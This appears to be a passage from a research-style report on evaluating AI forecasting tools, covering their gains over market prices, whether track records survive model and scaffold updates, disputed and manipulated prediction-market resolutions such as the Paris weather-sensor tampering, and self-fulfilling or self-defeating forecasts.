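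The June preprint tested whether forecasts add information to the market price, rather than whether they beat it. It pooled 370,972 forecasts by base models, from GPT-3.5 to the leading models of early 2026, and found an average gain of 0.0012 nats over the market price after correcting for bias. The gain did not rise over the two years. In the only round with published human forecasts, individual superforecasters added an average of 0.091 nats, about 75 times as much.

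The small figure for base models is fairly reliable, because it comes from 25 rounds and a check on held-out questions in one round also gave a result close to zero. The human figure is much less reliable. It comes from 23 superforecasters who answered about 28 market questions each, too few for a check on held-out questions. In the preprint's comparison on the same 56 questions, people led models by 0.087 nats, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.177.

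The figure for people may also depend on an old market price. The preprint gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on the 56 questions, while Dominus gives it 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round, using the due-date price. The two superforecaster scores are much closer, at 0.087 and 0.083. The preprint doesn't clearly state which price it used, but if it was the price from ten days before the due date, some of the information that people seemed to add may have been ten days of news. Most base models had no way to look up that news.

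Douven dealt with this timing problem by comparing each language model with the market price on the date its training data ended. The models were still much less accurate than the market, so old information doesn't fully explain why they do worse than current prices, though the cutoff dates are approximate.

*AIA Forecaster* gives a more favourable result for a system that does its own research. The developers tested the system on 322 heavily traded markets at five dates each. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but the best mixture of the two gave the system a weight of 0.33 (interval 0.12 to 0.47) and scored 0.106. These numbers imply that the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points, so it was not simply copying the market.

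This is the best evidence among these studies that an AI system can add information to prices in busy markets, but it comes from the developer's own backtest. If information about an outcome leaked into the backtest, it would look the same as information that the market lacked. The 1,610 forecasts also cover only 322 markets, so they provide less independent evidence than forecasts on 1,610 separate markets would.

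On the 76 ForecastBench market questions, the system's forecasts received a weight of 0.87 in the mixture with the market price, and adding the price made their score worse. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the forecasts' score of 0.075 matches that of the version of the system that had the price in its prompt. If the mixture used that version's forecasts, they already included the price, so adding it again could help little.

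### When a weaker model helps

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, explain how a worse forecaster can improve a better one. They consider the tool's disagreement with the price, d = f − q, and the price's error, e = q − y. The best weight and the resulting improvement in Brier score are

w = −average(d × e) / average(d²)

Improvement = [average(d × e)]² / average(d²)

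The tool helps if its forecasts tend to be below the price when the price is too high and above it when the price is too low. Even large disagreements with the price don't help unless they tend to correct its errors. This version also allows negative weights, since a tool that reliably disagrees in the wrong direction is informative too.

Tiwari and colleagues tested four open models on 4,974 resolved questions. The models had no web search and did not see the existing forecast, which came from a market, a crowd or a statistical program. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Yet a weighted combination of all four models' forecasts with the existing ones improved the score by 3.35%, from 0.0757 to 0.0732.

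The improvement was 0.0037 on the play-money site Manifold but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where luck could explain it. Among market and crowd questions, the models' total weight fell from 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Models may have less to add when the crowd is large, although the busiest questions may also differ in ways the study didn't measure.

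Showing the models the existing forecast roughly halved the improvement they could add to it, from 0.0015 to 0.0007 in Brier score. A developer who wants to combine a model's forecast with the market price should therefore get the forecast without showing the model the price, then combine the two. But the *AIA Forecaster* experiment showed that putting the price in the prompt makes the system's own forecasts more accurate, so the right choice depends on whether users will see the price separately.

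These forecasts were retrospective, so knowledge of the outcomes may have leaked into them. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the improvement was similar (0.0023), but its interval just included zero.

To make the results easier to compare, the last column of the table converts each gain to percentage points. It shows how far a signal with that gain would justify moving the price, up or down, on questions priced at 60%.

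| Forecaster | Reported gain over the price | Equivalent justified move |
|---|---|---|
| Single base models (June preprint) | 0.0012 nats | 2 points |
| Four open models, Polymarket (Tiwari and colleagues) | 0.0004 Brier, not significant | 2 points |
| Four open models, Manifold (Tiwari and colleagues) | 0.0037 Brier | 6 points |
| System with search, busy markets (*AIA Forecaster*) | 0.005 Brier | 7 points |
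| Individual superforecasters, one round (June preprint) | 0.091 nats | 21 points |

The Polymarket result agrees with the preprint, but the Manifold result is higher, even though the preprint also includes Manifold questions. This may be because Tiwari and colleagues combined four models, which averages out some of their errors, or because of leakage. The preprint found slightly more added information (0.0040 nats) in outside teams' systems, which are built around base models and often use research tools, but the difference depended on one especially good round.

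Peng and colleagues also found that a forecaster's individual rank is a poor guide to how much it adds to a combination. They compared language models on ForecastBench questions in 16 groups. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models together matched or beat the strongest model. Each group had about 70 pairs, so some may have won by luck, and the comparison was with another model rather than the market price.

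### When it matters where a probability came from

A user who only wants the best available probability may not care whether the tool worked it out or copied it. Someone deciding whether to fix a mortgage rate before a Federal Reserve meeting is well served by a tool that finds the futures price and explains it, as a careful person would. For this user the Brier score is the right measure, and a tool that ignored the market for the sake of originality would be worse. The user should still know that the number came from the market, because they can usually look up the price for free.

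A tool's record on market questions may depend on the market price, which the tool won't have when no market exists. Without the price, ForecastBench's base models did little better than constant 50% forecasts, so anyone who used their scores with the price to judge their answers about a company's private plans would be badly misled. *AIA Forecaster* gives the same warning about applying scores to subjects without markets. A developer can address this by publishing scores from runs in which the tool had no access to prices.

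Independence also matters when the market is wrong, because a tool that copies prices repeats the market's errors and can't warn anyone about them. Good Judgment says that after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve had finished raising rates, while its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. It argues that an AI system anchored to market trackers would have moved with the market. This is one example chosen by an interested party, but the argument applies to any forecaster that takes its probabilities from prices. The weights that Tiwari and colleagues found suggest that a tool is most likely to correct such errors in thinly traded markets.

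The third case arises when traders rely on the same tools. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a founder of the forecasting company Mantic, who says some customers already use its system when making trading decisions. A founder of Preseen expects consumer prediction markets to "soon just be dominated by AI forecasting systems". Both men sell such systems, so they have reason to exaggerate the systems' influence. But if they are right, a tool's agreement with the market will become weaker evidence that either is correct. Suppose the price is 60% and new information justifies 70%. If the tool copies the price and traders follow the tool, both can stay at 60%.

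Heavy use of AI by traders could also hide a tool's contribution. If traders act on its forecasts within minutes, the price will contain the tool's information, and the tool will appear to add nothing when compared with a later price. An evaluator should therefore compare the forecast with the last price from before anyone could see the forecast. If the price then moves towards the forecast, the forecast may have contained information that the price did not yet reflect, or traders may simply have followed it. The outcomes of many questions can distinguish these explanations, because traders who follow a mistaken forecast make the price less accurate.

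## Whether a record carries over to new versions, scaffolds and prompts

A forecasting record is evidence about the system that made the forecasts, but the tool a user opens may be a different system with the same name. Developers replace base models, rewrite prompts and cut the number of runs to save money. How much of the old record still applies depends on which parts changed and how much each contributed to the score.

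### The tested system

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting system in unusual detail. The table compares that system with a hypothetical product that a company could sell under the same name.

| Part | Murphy's tested system | A possible product with the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash to filter and summarise search results | The cheaper model throughout |
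| Prompt | A fixed template, with the market price where one exists | The user's own wording, without a price |
| Search | The Brave search engine, plus tools for share prices and Wikipedia pages | Another search engine and no special tools |
| Runs | Five per question | One |
| Combination | Average of the five in log odds, moved towards a prior estimate when they disagree | None |
| Correction | Limits of 5% and 95%, then recalibration with an offset for each source of questions | Constants fitted to an older model |
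| Budget | Up to ten steps and ten minutes, at about 60 cents a question | Whatever the user's subscription covers |

Some parts of a forecasting system can't carry over even if the developer keeps them. Murphy's recalibration depends on the question's source, such as Polymarket or a database of share prices. A question that a user types in comes from none of these sources.

Few papers disclose this much. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which left out the scaffold. None of the eight papers on agents reported what the forecasts cost to run. Even a full list needs careful reading. For example, the model labeled "GPT-5" in Murphy's results is listed in full as GPT-5.4.

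### How much each part matters

The cost of running a system once instead of several times follows from the Brier score. If a tool averages several forecasts of the same event, then

Average Brier score of the single runs = Brier score of the averaged forecast + variance between runs

Murphy's system forecast five times whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The five probabilities averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. WorldAtlas did not make the change, so the averaged forecast has a Brier score of 0.57² = 0.32, while a single run scores 0.32 + 0.20² = 0.36 on average. The loss of 0.04 would be the same if the answer had been Yes. Murphy chose this question to illustrate disagreement between runs, so the typical loss is probably smaller, but even half of it would be enough to reorder a leaderboard.

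To compare base models, Metaculus entered 65 of its own bots in the spring 2026 tournament, nearly all with the same prompt. When these bots were scored only against each other, GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 peer-score points per question (interval 7.2 to 15.5), ahead of its successor GPT-5.2 with 8.6 (5.1 to 12.1). Both used a high-effort setting, which lets the model reason for longer. GPT-5.2 scored 6.5 at the default setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 at high effort and 6.2 at the default. The intervals overlap, so luck could explain all of these differences, but the results don't support assuming that a newer version forecasts at least as well as the old one. A developer can also lower the effort setting without changing the model's name.

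In earlier seasons, the choice of base model mattered more than the scaffold around it. The best of Metaculus's plain bots, which combine five runs of a simple prompt, came first in the first quarter of 2025 and second in the second quarter. By autumn 2025 most developers were using leading models, and Metaculus concluded that scaffolds had come to make a much larger difference. The best plain bot fell to 14th that season and to 18th in spring 2026.

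In the autumn tournament, the top five bots with scaffolds beat their plain baseline by 5 to 11 peer-score points a question. Metaculus estimates that base models gain about 0.9 points a month and that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress. At that rate, the five scaffolds were worth about six to 12 months. These were the best five of more than 100 bots, so luck probably inflated their lead.

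A scaffold's value also depends on the model inside it. In Murphy's backtest, adding a structured summary of the evidence and a more careful way of averaging raised Kimi K2.5's Brier Index from 65.8 to 72.0. The same additions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 70.9 to 73.3 and did not significantly improve the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Replacing Gemini with Kimi lowered the score by only 1.3 points in the full scaffold, but would have lowered it by about five in a simpler one. So whether a record carries over to a new base model can depend on the scaffold.

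A prompt's advantage in development may not carry over to live forecasting. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts close to the crowd's. The tuned prompt beat the ordinary one in development, but in the live autumn tournament it scored 2.76 points a question, against 4.71 for the ordinary one, over about 350 questions. Agreement with the crowd was evidently a poor substitute for outcomes as a tuning target. In spring, however, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh of the 65, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at its default setting, so one season is too little to rank two prompts.

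No search service was consistently best across three seasons of Metaculus tournaments, but Murphy rejected several because they lacked reliable date filters or returned only short extracts, which made the forecasts worse.

Ordinary programming errors can outweigh all of this. One leading open-source bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake over units, and about 150 points by missing ten questions. In the spring tournament, only 66 points separated ninth place from tenth. Any update can introduce such an error, and the old record would not show it.

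### Ageing without any change

A tool's accuracy can drift even if its developer doesn't change it. The model's knowledge gets older, and a tool that relies on particular websites loses evidence if they close or start charging for access. A recalibration fitted in calm months can also become wrong in a crisis.

Wilson and Bash report that a plain bot using GPT-4o came fourth in Metaculus's tournament for the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the next tournament and 44th, second to last, in the one after that. Its rivals were switching to better models during those months, so the fall in rank doesn't show how much the bot itself declined.

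*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested fixed models on questions generated from daily news and found that accuracy declined smoothly over four years, by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models access to news articles reduced the decline but didn't remove it. These were backtests, so some of the apparent decline may come from models having memorized the answers to older questions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites experiments in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on tasks about the future.

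More recent measurements suggest that scores can drift up or down. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, grouped test questions by the date of the underlying material. As the material became more recent, two versions of GPT-5.6 scored lower at predicting which papers a scientific article cites and higher at answering questions about news. The researchers also used 19 open models and 12 datasets to test how well a model's score in one period predicts its score in a later one. Older scores were worse predictors, with no sudden break at any age. On a coding test, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the latest available score was 12 months old rather than one month old.

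None of these tests involved forecasting world events, so forecasting records may age at a different rate. The general lesson probably still applies, because forecasting questions change with the news, at least as much as patents or medical abstracts change over time.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Many forecasting tools send their prompts to a model run by another company, which can change the model without telling the tool's developer. Some model names are aliases for whichever version the provider currently recommends. Others include a date and should always refer to the same version.

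In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and interfaces of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list showing which version each alias currently referred to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. No provider gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one in its published evaluations.

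*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for changes in 189 hosted models by requesting a single token (a word or part of a word) from each one every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities of the possible tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that the provider has changed something. The method found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the models. All but three involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which users might expect to be stable. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. The method is so sensitive that it may also detect changes too small to affect a forecast.

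A dated model name is not a complete safeguard against changes in behaviour. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had GPT-4.1 make 5,400 investment decisions about invented start-ups in September 2025, and repeated them a year later with identical prompts and the same dated model name. The founder's university, sex and origin affected the decisions differently in the second year (p = 0.005 in a joint test of all nine effects). The premium for an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Another repeat, five weeks after the second test, showed no detectable change.

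Facchini's study is about bias, and no single effect passed the strictest test. There is also no record from the 2025 run of which model the provider served. The study is still a reason to doubt that a dated model name guarantees identical forecasts a year later.

### New models arrive before the scores do

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 2 September. According to Facchini, Google began sending requests for the older model to the newer one on 8 October and disclosed this in a change log. If a developer had entered a tool built on Gemini 3.7 Flash in ForecastBench on the day the model came out, the 50-day wait would have kept the tool out of the overall ranking until 2 October at the earliest, six days before it began running on a different model.

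Fifty days is also too short to establish a small lead. Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a gap of 0.017 takes about 600 questions, or about eight months of FutureEval at its present pace. Murphy describes a similar problem in development, because ForecastBench accepts only two variants every two weeks, too few for a developer to test live which component helps.

Providers decide how long a model remains available. Of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available by the same route a year later. OpenAI then gave three months' notice that it would withdraw the model, although its stated policy is to give six.

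### Four rules for an update

The strictest rule is to restart the record at every change. Every score then belongs to the current version, but a tool updated monthly never has more than a month of evidence. The rule also discourages developers from fixing bugs, and it lets a developer with a poor record erase it by making a trivial change.

Running the old and new versions side by side on the same live questions is much more informative. Their forecasts are usually close, so luck has less effect on the difference between their scores. If the two versions' forecasts typically differ by 5 percentage points, about 200 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a worsening of 0.01 in Brier score. If they typically differ by 15 points, it would take about 1,800 questions.

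Side-by-side forecasts also give some information before any question resolves. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. On the fixed set, the evaluator also measures how often two consecutive versions choose different actions, such as answering or declining. For forecasts, the equivalent of this measure is the typical distance D between the two versions' probabilities (the square root of the average squared difference). It limits how bad the new version's score can be:

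√(new Brier score) ≤ √(old Brier score) + D

If the old version scores 0.10 on the shared questions and D is 3 percentage points, the new version can't score worse than 0.12. It would score 0.12 only if the update moved every forecast away from the outcome.

Continuing to use an old version requires someone to keep paying for it and its provider to keep serving it. Its performance may also decline as it ages. Metaculus used its GPT-4o bot as a fixed point of comparison between seasons and found that other bots were improving relative to it, but some of that apparent improvement may have come from the GPT-4o bot getting worse.

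A third rule is to certify the developer's process instead of the system. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update until it meets set safety and performance standards. A forecasting company could publish its checks and the results of every past update. This suits products that change weekly, but even a good history of updates is a small sample. If ten updates in a row did no harm, the true share of harmful updates could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Checks before an update also miss changes that the model's provider makes later. Facchini therefore recommends testing again after a redirect or withdrawal notice, and recording which model answered each request.

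The remaining rule is to carry the record over but give it less weight. This needs no cooperation from the provider and can start on the day of the update, so it is the most practical default when a side-by-side test is impossible.

### A worked discount

The discount treats the old record as a limited number of observations of the new version. It works best when applied to the tool's lead over the market price, because raw scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Similarly, Thomas and colleagues found that using only the latest month's scores improved predictions of how well models would do, but not the choice of the best model, because much of the error was common to all the models.

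Let N be the number of old questions, σ the standard deviation of the lead from question to question, and τ the typical change in a tool's true lead from one version to the next. The old record is then worth k questions on the new version:

k = 1 / (1/N + τ²/σ²)

Suppose the old version led the market by 0.02 over 400 independent questions, σ is 0.15 and τ is 0.015. Then k = 1/(1/400 + 1/100) = 80. Even a record of a million questions would count as only 100, because the remaining uncertainty is about the update. The estimate for the new version is the weighted average

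Estimated lead = (k × old lead + n × new lead) / (k + n)

where n is the number of questions on which the new version has a score. The table supposes that the new version is doing worse, trailing the market by 0.01.

| New questions | Restarted record | Old record at full weight | Discounted record | 95% margin for the discounted record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.020 | 0.020 | ±0.033 |
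| 40 | −0.010 | 0.017 | 0.010 | ±0.027 |
| 160 | −0.010 | 0.011 | 0.000 | ±0.019 |
| 400 | −0.010 | 0.005 | −0.005 | ±0.013 |

The old version's lead over the market was 0.020, with a margin of ±0.015, so it was statistically significant. When the update is released, the best estimate of the lead stays at 0.020, but the margin more than doubles and the lead is no longer significant. A company that still advertises "beats the market" at that point is claiming more than it knows. If the old record were counted at full weight, the estimate would still show a lead after the new version had given disappointing results on 400 questions.

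Choosing τ is difficult. A developer with many past updates can estimate it from how much the lead changed each time, after allowing for luck. A developer with few updates has to guess, and the guess makes a large difference, since the old record counts for 24 questions if τ is 0.03 and 277 if it is 0.005. The developer can also give questions less weight as they age, for example by halving it every six months, though nobody seems to have measured the right rate for forecasting.

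Developers have an incentive to describe a new base model as a minor update, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on their labels. The distance D between the two versions' forecasts on open questions is a better guide. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt should leave D close to the ordinary variation between runs, in which case the old record can keep nearly all its weight. If D is much larger than that variation, the evaluator should choose a larger τ.

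## Disputed and manipulated resolutions

A tool's forecasting scores depend on rulings about what happened. If a ruling is wrong, a confident, correct forecast is scored as a large error. Some of the people who can influence a ruling have bet money on the question.

### Who decides

Like Metaculus, Kalshi resolves disputes internally, according to Webull. Staff can misread a source, or find that the wording of a question fits two readings equally well. Platforms sometimes annul a question instead of ruling on it. The platform itself, as their employer, and its biggest customers are best placed to pressure staff.

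When a question names a data source, staff have less to judge, but the ruling then depends on whoever runs the source or can tamper with it. Sources also revise their figures. Paleka and colleagues mention that in 2002 Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer show the original numbers. A question about Enron's profits could therefore resolve differently in a later backtest than it would have at the time.

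Language models resolve questions when there are too many for people to check. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5%, which comes from an earlier paper by Paleka and others, who resolved questions with the AI search service Perplexity. Someone could influence such a ruling by publishing a false report where the model will find it. If the same base model makes the forecasts and resolves the questions, it may also misread the same evidence twice. Suppose this happens on three of 100 questions, and each time the tool gives 95% to the wrong answer while a better-informed rival gives it 5%. The three wrong rulings improve the tool's average Brier score by 0.027 and worsen the rival's by the same amount.

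Polymarket leaves disputes to UMA, a separate service whose digital tokens carry votes:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a bond of $750, according to CoinDesk (2025).
2. Traders who disagree can challenge the proposal.
3. After a second challenge, UMA's token holders vote, as The Defiant explains. People with more tokens have more votes, and the result decides who gets paid.

Token holders can misjudge a question just as staff can, and they may also have bet on it. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises an analysis of these votes that the Wall Street Journal published in May 2026. The newspaper linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. The Defiant adds that at least one voter had a financial stake in about one dispute in five, and that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in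 most disputes. One voter, known as "Scout", told the newspaper that he routinely bets on disputes he helps to resolve.

Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. Even if all those votes were wrong, they would add at most 0.002 to the average Brier score across all contracts. But several disputes have involved very large markets, so a live test that favours popular events, such as Prophet Arena, may contain a larger share of disputed contracts. In ForecastBench's early question bank, 914 of the 2,027 questions from markets and forecasting sites came from Polymarket.

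### Predicting the ruling instead of the event

If rulings are wrong at random with probability e, an event with a true chance p goes into the record as a Yes with probability

r = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting r, the chance of the recorded outcome. If 3% of rulings are wrong, someone who thinks an event is 99% likely should report about 96%. Reporting 99% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0009 but the expected log score by 0.025.

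Users want the probability of the event, so a tool tuned to such rulings can mislead them, especially about small risks. With the same 3% error rate, the forecast with the best expected score for a one-in-a-thousand risk is 3.1%, about 30 times the true probability.

Random errors in resolving questions also make the difference between good and bad forecasters look smaller. A perfect forecaster would have an average Brier score of 0.03 instead of 0, while one who always says 50% would still average 0.25.

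Paleka and colleagues work out the best cap under the log score for questions whose true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If e is the share of rulings that are wrong, the lower limit is 2e/(1 + 2e). When e is 3%, the limits are 5.7% and 94.3%. The limits of 5% and 95% in Murphy's system would be best if 2.6% of rulings were wrong.

Many errors are predictable, because the people who rule have habits. If a is the chance that they rule No when the event happened, and b the chance that they rule Yes when it didn't, the best report is

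r = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

### A minerals deal and a suit

In March 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk reports that the price of Yes jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and that the market resolved Yes even though Ukraine and the US had reached no official agreement. A forecaster who had said 9% got a Brier score of 0.83, but would have got 0.008 if the market had resolved No.

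Many users suspected that a large UMA holder had manipulated the vote. Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a pseudonymous user, Tenadome, who blamed negligence instead. Tenadome said the usual large voters, who don't trade on Polymarket, ignored a rule clarification to collect their voting rewards and avoid a penalty. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Nobody has proved manipulation, but negligence would have damaged a forecaster's score just as much.

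A few months later, traders staked far more on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. The Defiant reports that the BBC and Reuters described an outfit he wore in June as a suit. But UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* puts the final vote at 93% for "no suit" and the total trading at $242 million.

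UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion. He argued that voters have a strong incentive to follow the rules because their tokens would become worthless if the system were manipulated. This gives most holders a good reason to vote honestly most of the time, but the incentive is weaker for a voter who stands to win more on a single dispute than their tokens would lose in value.

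The price of Yes never went above 20 cents in the market's final days, which, according to the guide, suggests that traders expected the voters to follow precedent. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that Zelensky would wear what most people call a suit, but thought there was an 80% chance that the voters would reject it if he did, and no chance that they would accept anything less. The formula gives a forecast of 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. That forecast would have scored 0.03, compared with 0.81 for a forecast of 90% (lower is better), so a good score depended far more on knowing how UMA's voters would decide than on knowing what Zelensky would wear.

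The disputes continued in 2026. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* describes a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, but 98.6% of the voting power went to No. In June, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement met the requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine token holders controlled half the voting power.

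### A temperature spike in Paris

Polymarket used to settle bets on the daily high temperature in Paris with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the recorded temperature there rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity fell sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). A similar spike had occurred on 6 April.

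NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader staked $119 against a high of 18°C on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. Those figures imply a market probability of more than 99% for 18°C. An analytics firm found that no other station in the area recorded the temperature spike.

France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. Its statement, quoted by DL News, cited the sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". Members of a weather forum suggested that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that nobody had confirmed the exact cause. The sensor is on a public road and would not have been hard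 to reach, according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*.

On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, but the market still relied on a single source. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) says that the company neither announced the change nor reversed the payouts.

A question about the daily high is especially vulnerable because one reading can decide it. ForecastBench has asked about daily average temperatures at French stations instead. A 5°C spike lasting 12 minutes would raise the average of readings taken evenly through the day by only about 0.04°C.

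The trader's profit also shows why manipulation differs from random error. At even odds, the same $119 would have won only another $119. Tampering is most profitable when the market odds imply near certainty, so it tends to affect the forecasts whose scores would suffer most from a wrong ruling.

### Threats against a reporter

On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, and Fabian reported the impact for the Times of Israel. Polymarket users had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the rules, an intercepted missile didn't count, even if its debris landed in Israel, so people who had bet on No wanted Fabian to write that Israel had intercepted this one (Fabian, 2026, *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*).

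Several strangers asked Fabian to correct his report. Someone circulated a forged email in which he seemed to agree, and a trader offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him. A man who said Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000 then threatened his life. Fabian went to the police and did not change the report. In an interview with the Washington Post that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried, he said he had at least considered revising it. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

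The forged email is the most worrying detail for automatic resolution because someone could forge it without Fabian's cooperation, and a language model that searched for the latest news might have accepted it as a correction.

### Who gains when a tool's forecast is at stake

When a developer trades on its tool's forecasts, as FutureSearch does, a favourable ruling earns it money and improves the tool's published record. On Polymarket, a developer could propose the outcome, argue for it in public and buy votes under names that nobody connects with the tool.

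An AI tool's customers can also have a stake in the measurements used to score its forecasts. Readings from the station at Charles de Gaulle also matter for parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement meets a set condition, without proof of loss. A policyholder who used an AI tool to forecast the weather there could profit from a false reading, whether it helped or hurt the tool's record.

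For the record alone, changing one ruling is seldom worth the trouble. If a forecaster gave probability q to what really happened, a wrong ruling worsens the average Brier score by (2q − 1)/N and the average log score by ln(q/(1 − q))/N, where N is the number of questions. With 300 questions, the effects are:

| Probability given to the true outcome | Rise in average Brier score | Fall in average log score |
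|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0020 | 0.005 |
| 95% | 0.0030 | 0.010 |
| 99% | 0.0033 | 0.015 |
| 99.9% | 0.0033 | 0.023 |

One wrong ruling on a 99% forecast worsens the Brier score by about a fifth of the superforecasters' early-2026 lead of 0.017. Under the log score, one wrong ruling on a 99.9% forecast can outweigh a real advantage of 0.02 per question over the whole record.

Comparisons on shared questions are more robust to wrong rulings. If two forecasters assigned probabilities f and g to the outcome that actually occurred, a wrong ruling changes the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions by 2(f − g)/N, which is zero if they agreed. This protection is weaker on ForecastBench, where the superforecasters and today's AI systems answered different questions. The difficulty adjustment restores some of it on market questions, because a ruling that goes against the forecast usually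 goes against the market price as well.

### Repairs

Requiring two of three sources to agree would keep a single bad sensor or report from deciding the outcome. If each source is wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. News outlets often aren't independent, though. India's Economic Times had already repeated Fabian's report, so counting it as a second source would have added nothing. Three weather stations some distance apart would work better, since someone would have to tamper with at least two of them to change the result.

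Astral Codex Ten complains that prediction markets are constantly "gaming resolution criteria". Question writers can make this harder by settling the rules before forecasts begin. The rules should define words such as "suit" and "permanent" and specify which edition of the data will be used. Any later clarification has to bind the people who decide the outcome, or voters can ignore it, as Tenadome said they did in the minerals market.

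The conditions for voiding a question also need to be set in advance, because a void granted after the outcome is known helps whoever forecast badly. Someone with no bet and no tool in the contest should decide whether to void a question, and should publish each void with the reason.

Appeals can distort a record if only the developer files them. Suppose 12 of 300 rulings are wrong, six against a tool and six in its favour, and the tool gave one side an 80% probability each time. The errors cancel out in its Brier score. If the developer gets the six unfavourable rulings corrected and doesn't report the others, the score improves by an undeserved 0.012. An independent auditor can prevent this by checking a random sample of all rulings. If the auditor finds six errors in 200, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 6%.

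Evaluators can publish three scores: one with every ruling as it stands, one without the disputed questions, and one with the disputed rulings reversed. A lead that holds up in all three doesn't depend on the disputes. Publishing only the score without disputed questions isn't safe, because if any challenge were enough to remove a question, a developer could remove a bad result by paying the bond required to challenge it.

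When an audit has established the error rate, an evaluator can also correct the scores:

Corrected score = [(1 − e) × score under the ruling − e × score under the opposite ruling] / (1 − 2e)

On average, the corrected score equals the score that correct rulings would have given, so a forecaster who believes an event is 99% likely once again does best by reporting 99%. The correction works only if errors are equally likely on every question. It would fail on the Paris temperature market, where the chance of an error depended on how much a trader could win by heating a sensor.

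## Forecasts that change the outcome

Even if every ruling is correct, a record can mislead when the forecasts helped to decide what happened. If a newspaper's AI tool predicts a run on a bank, readers may withdraw their money and cause one, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. If a tool warns that a dam may fail and engineers reinforce it, the forecast is self-defeating. Both forecasts are performative, meaning that publishing them changes the probability of the event. This differs from tampering, such as heating a weather station's sensor, which makes the record inaccurate without changing the weather.

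### Why a heeded warning looks like a mistake

Suppose a tool gives each of 100 hospitals an 80% chance of a serious cyberattack within a year, and this is exactly right if the hospitals do nothing. In response, they improve their defences, and hackers succeed at only ten. The warnings have prevented about 70 attacks, but the tool's average Brier score is 0.58, far worse than the 0.25 it would get for answering 50% every time. On a calibration chart, it looks far too alarmist. A rival tool that forecasts 10% after the hospitals have acted prevents no attacks but scores 0.09.

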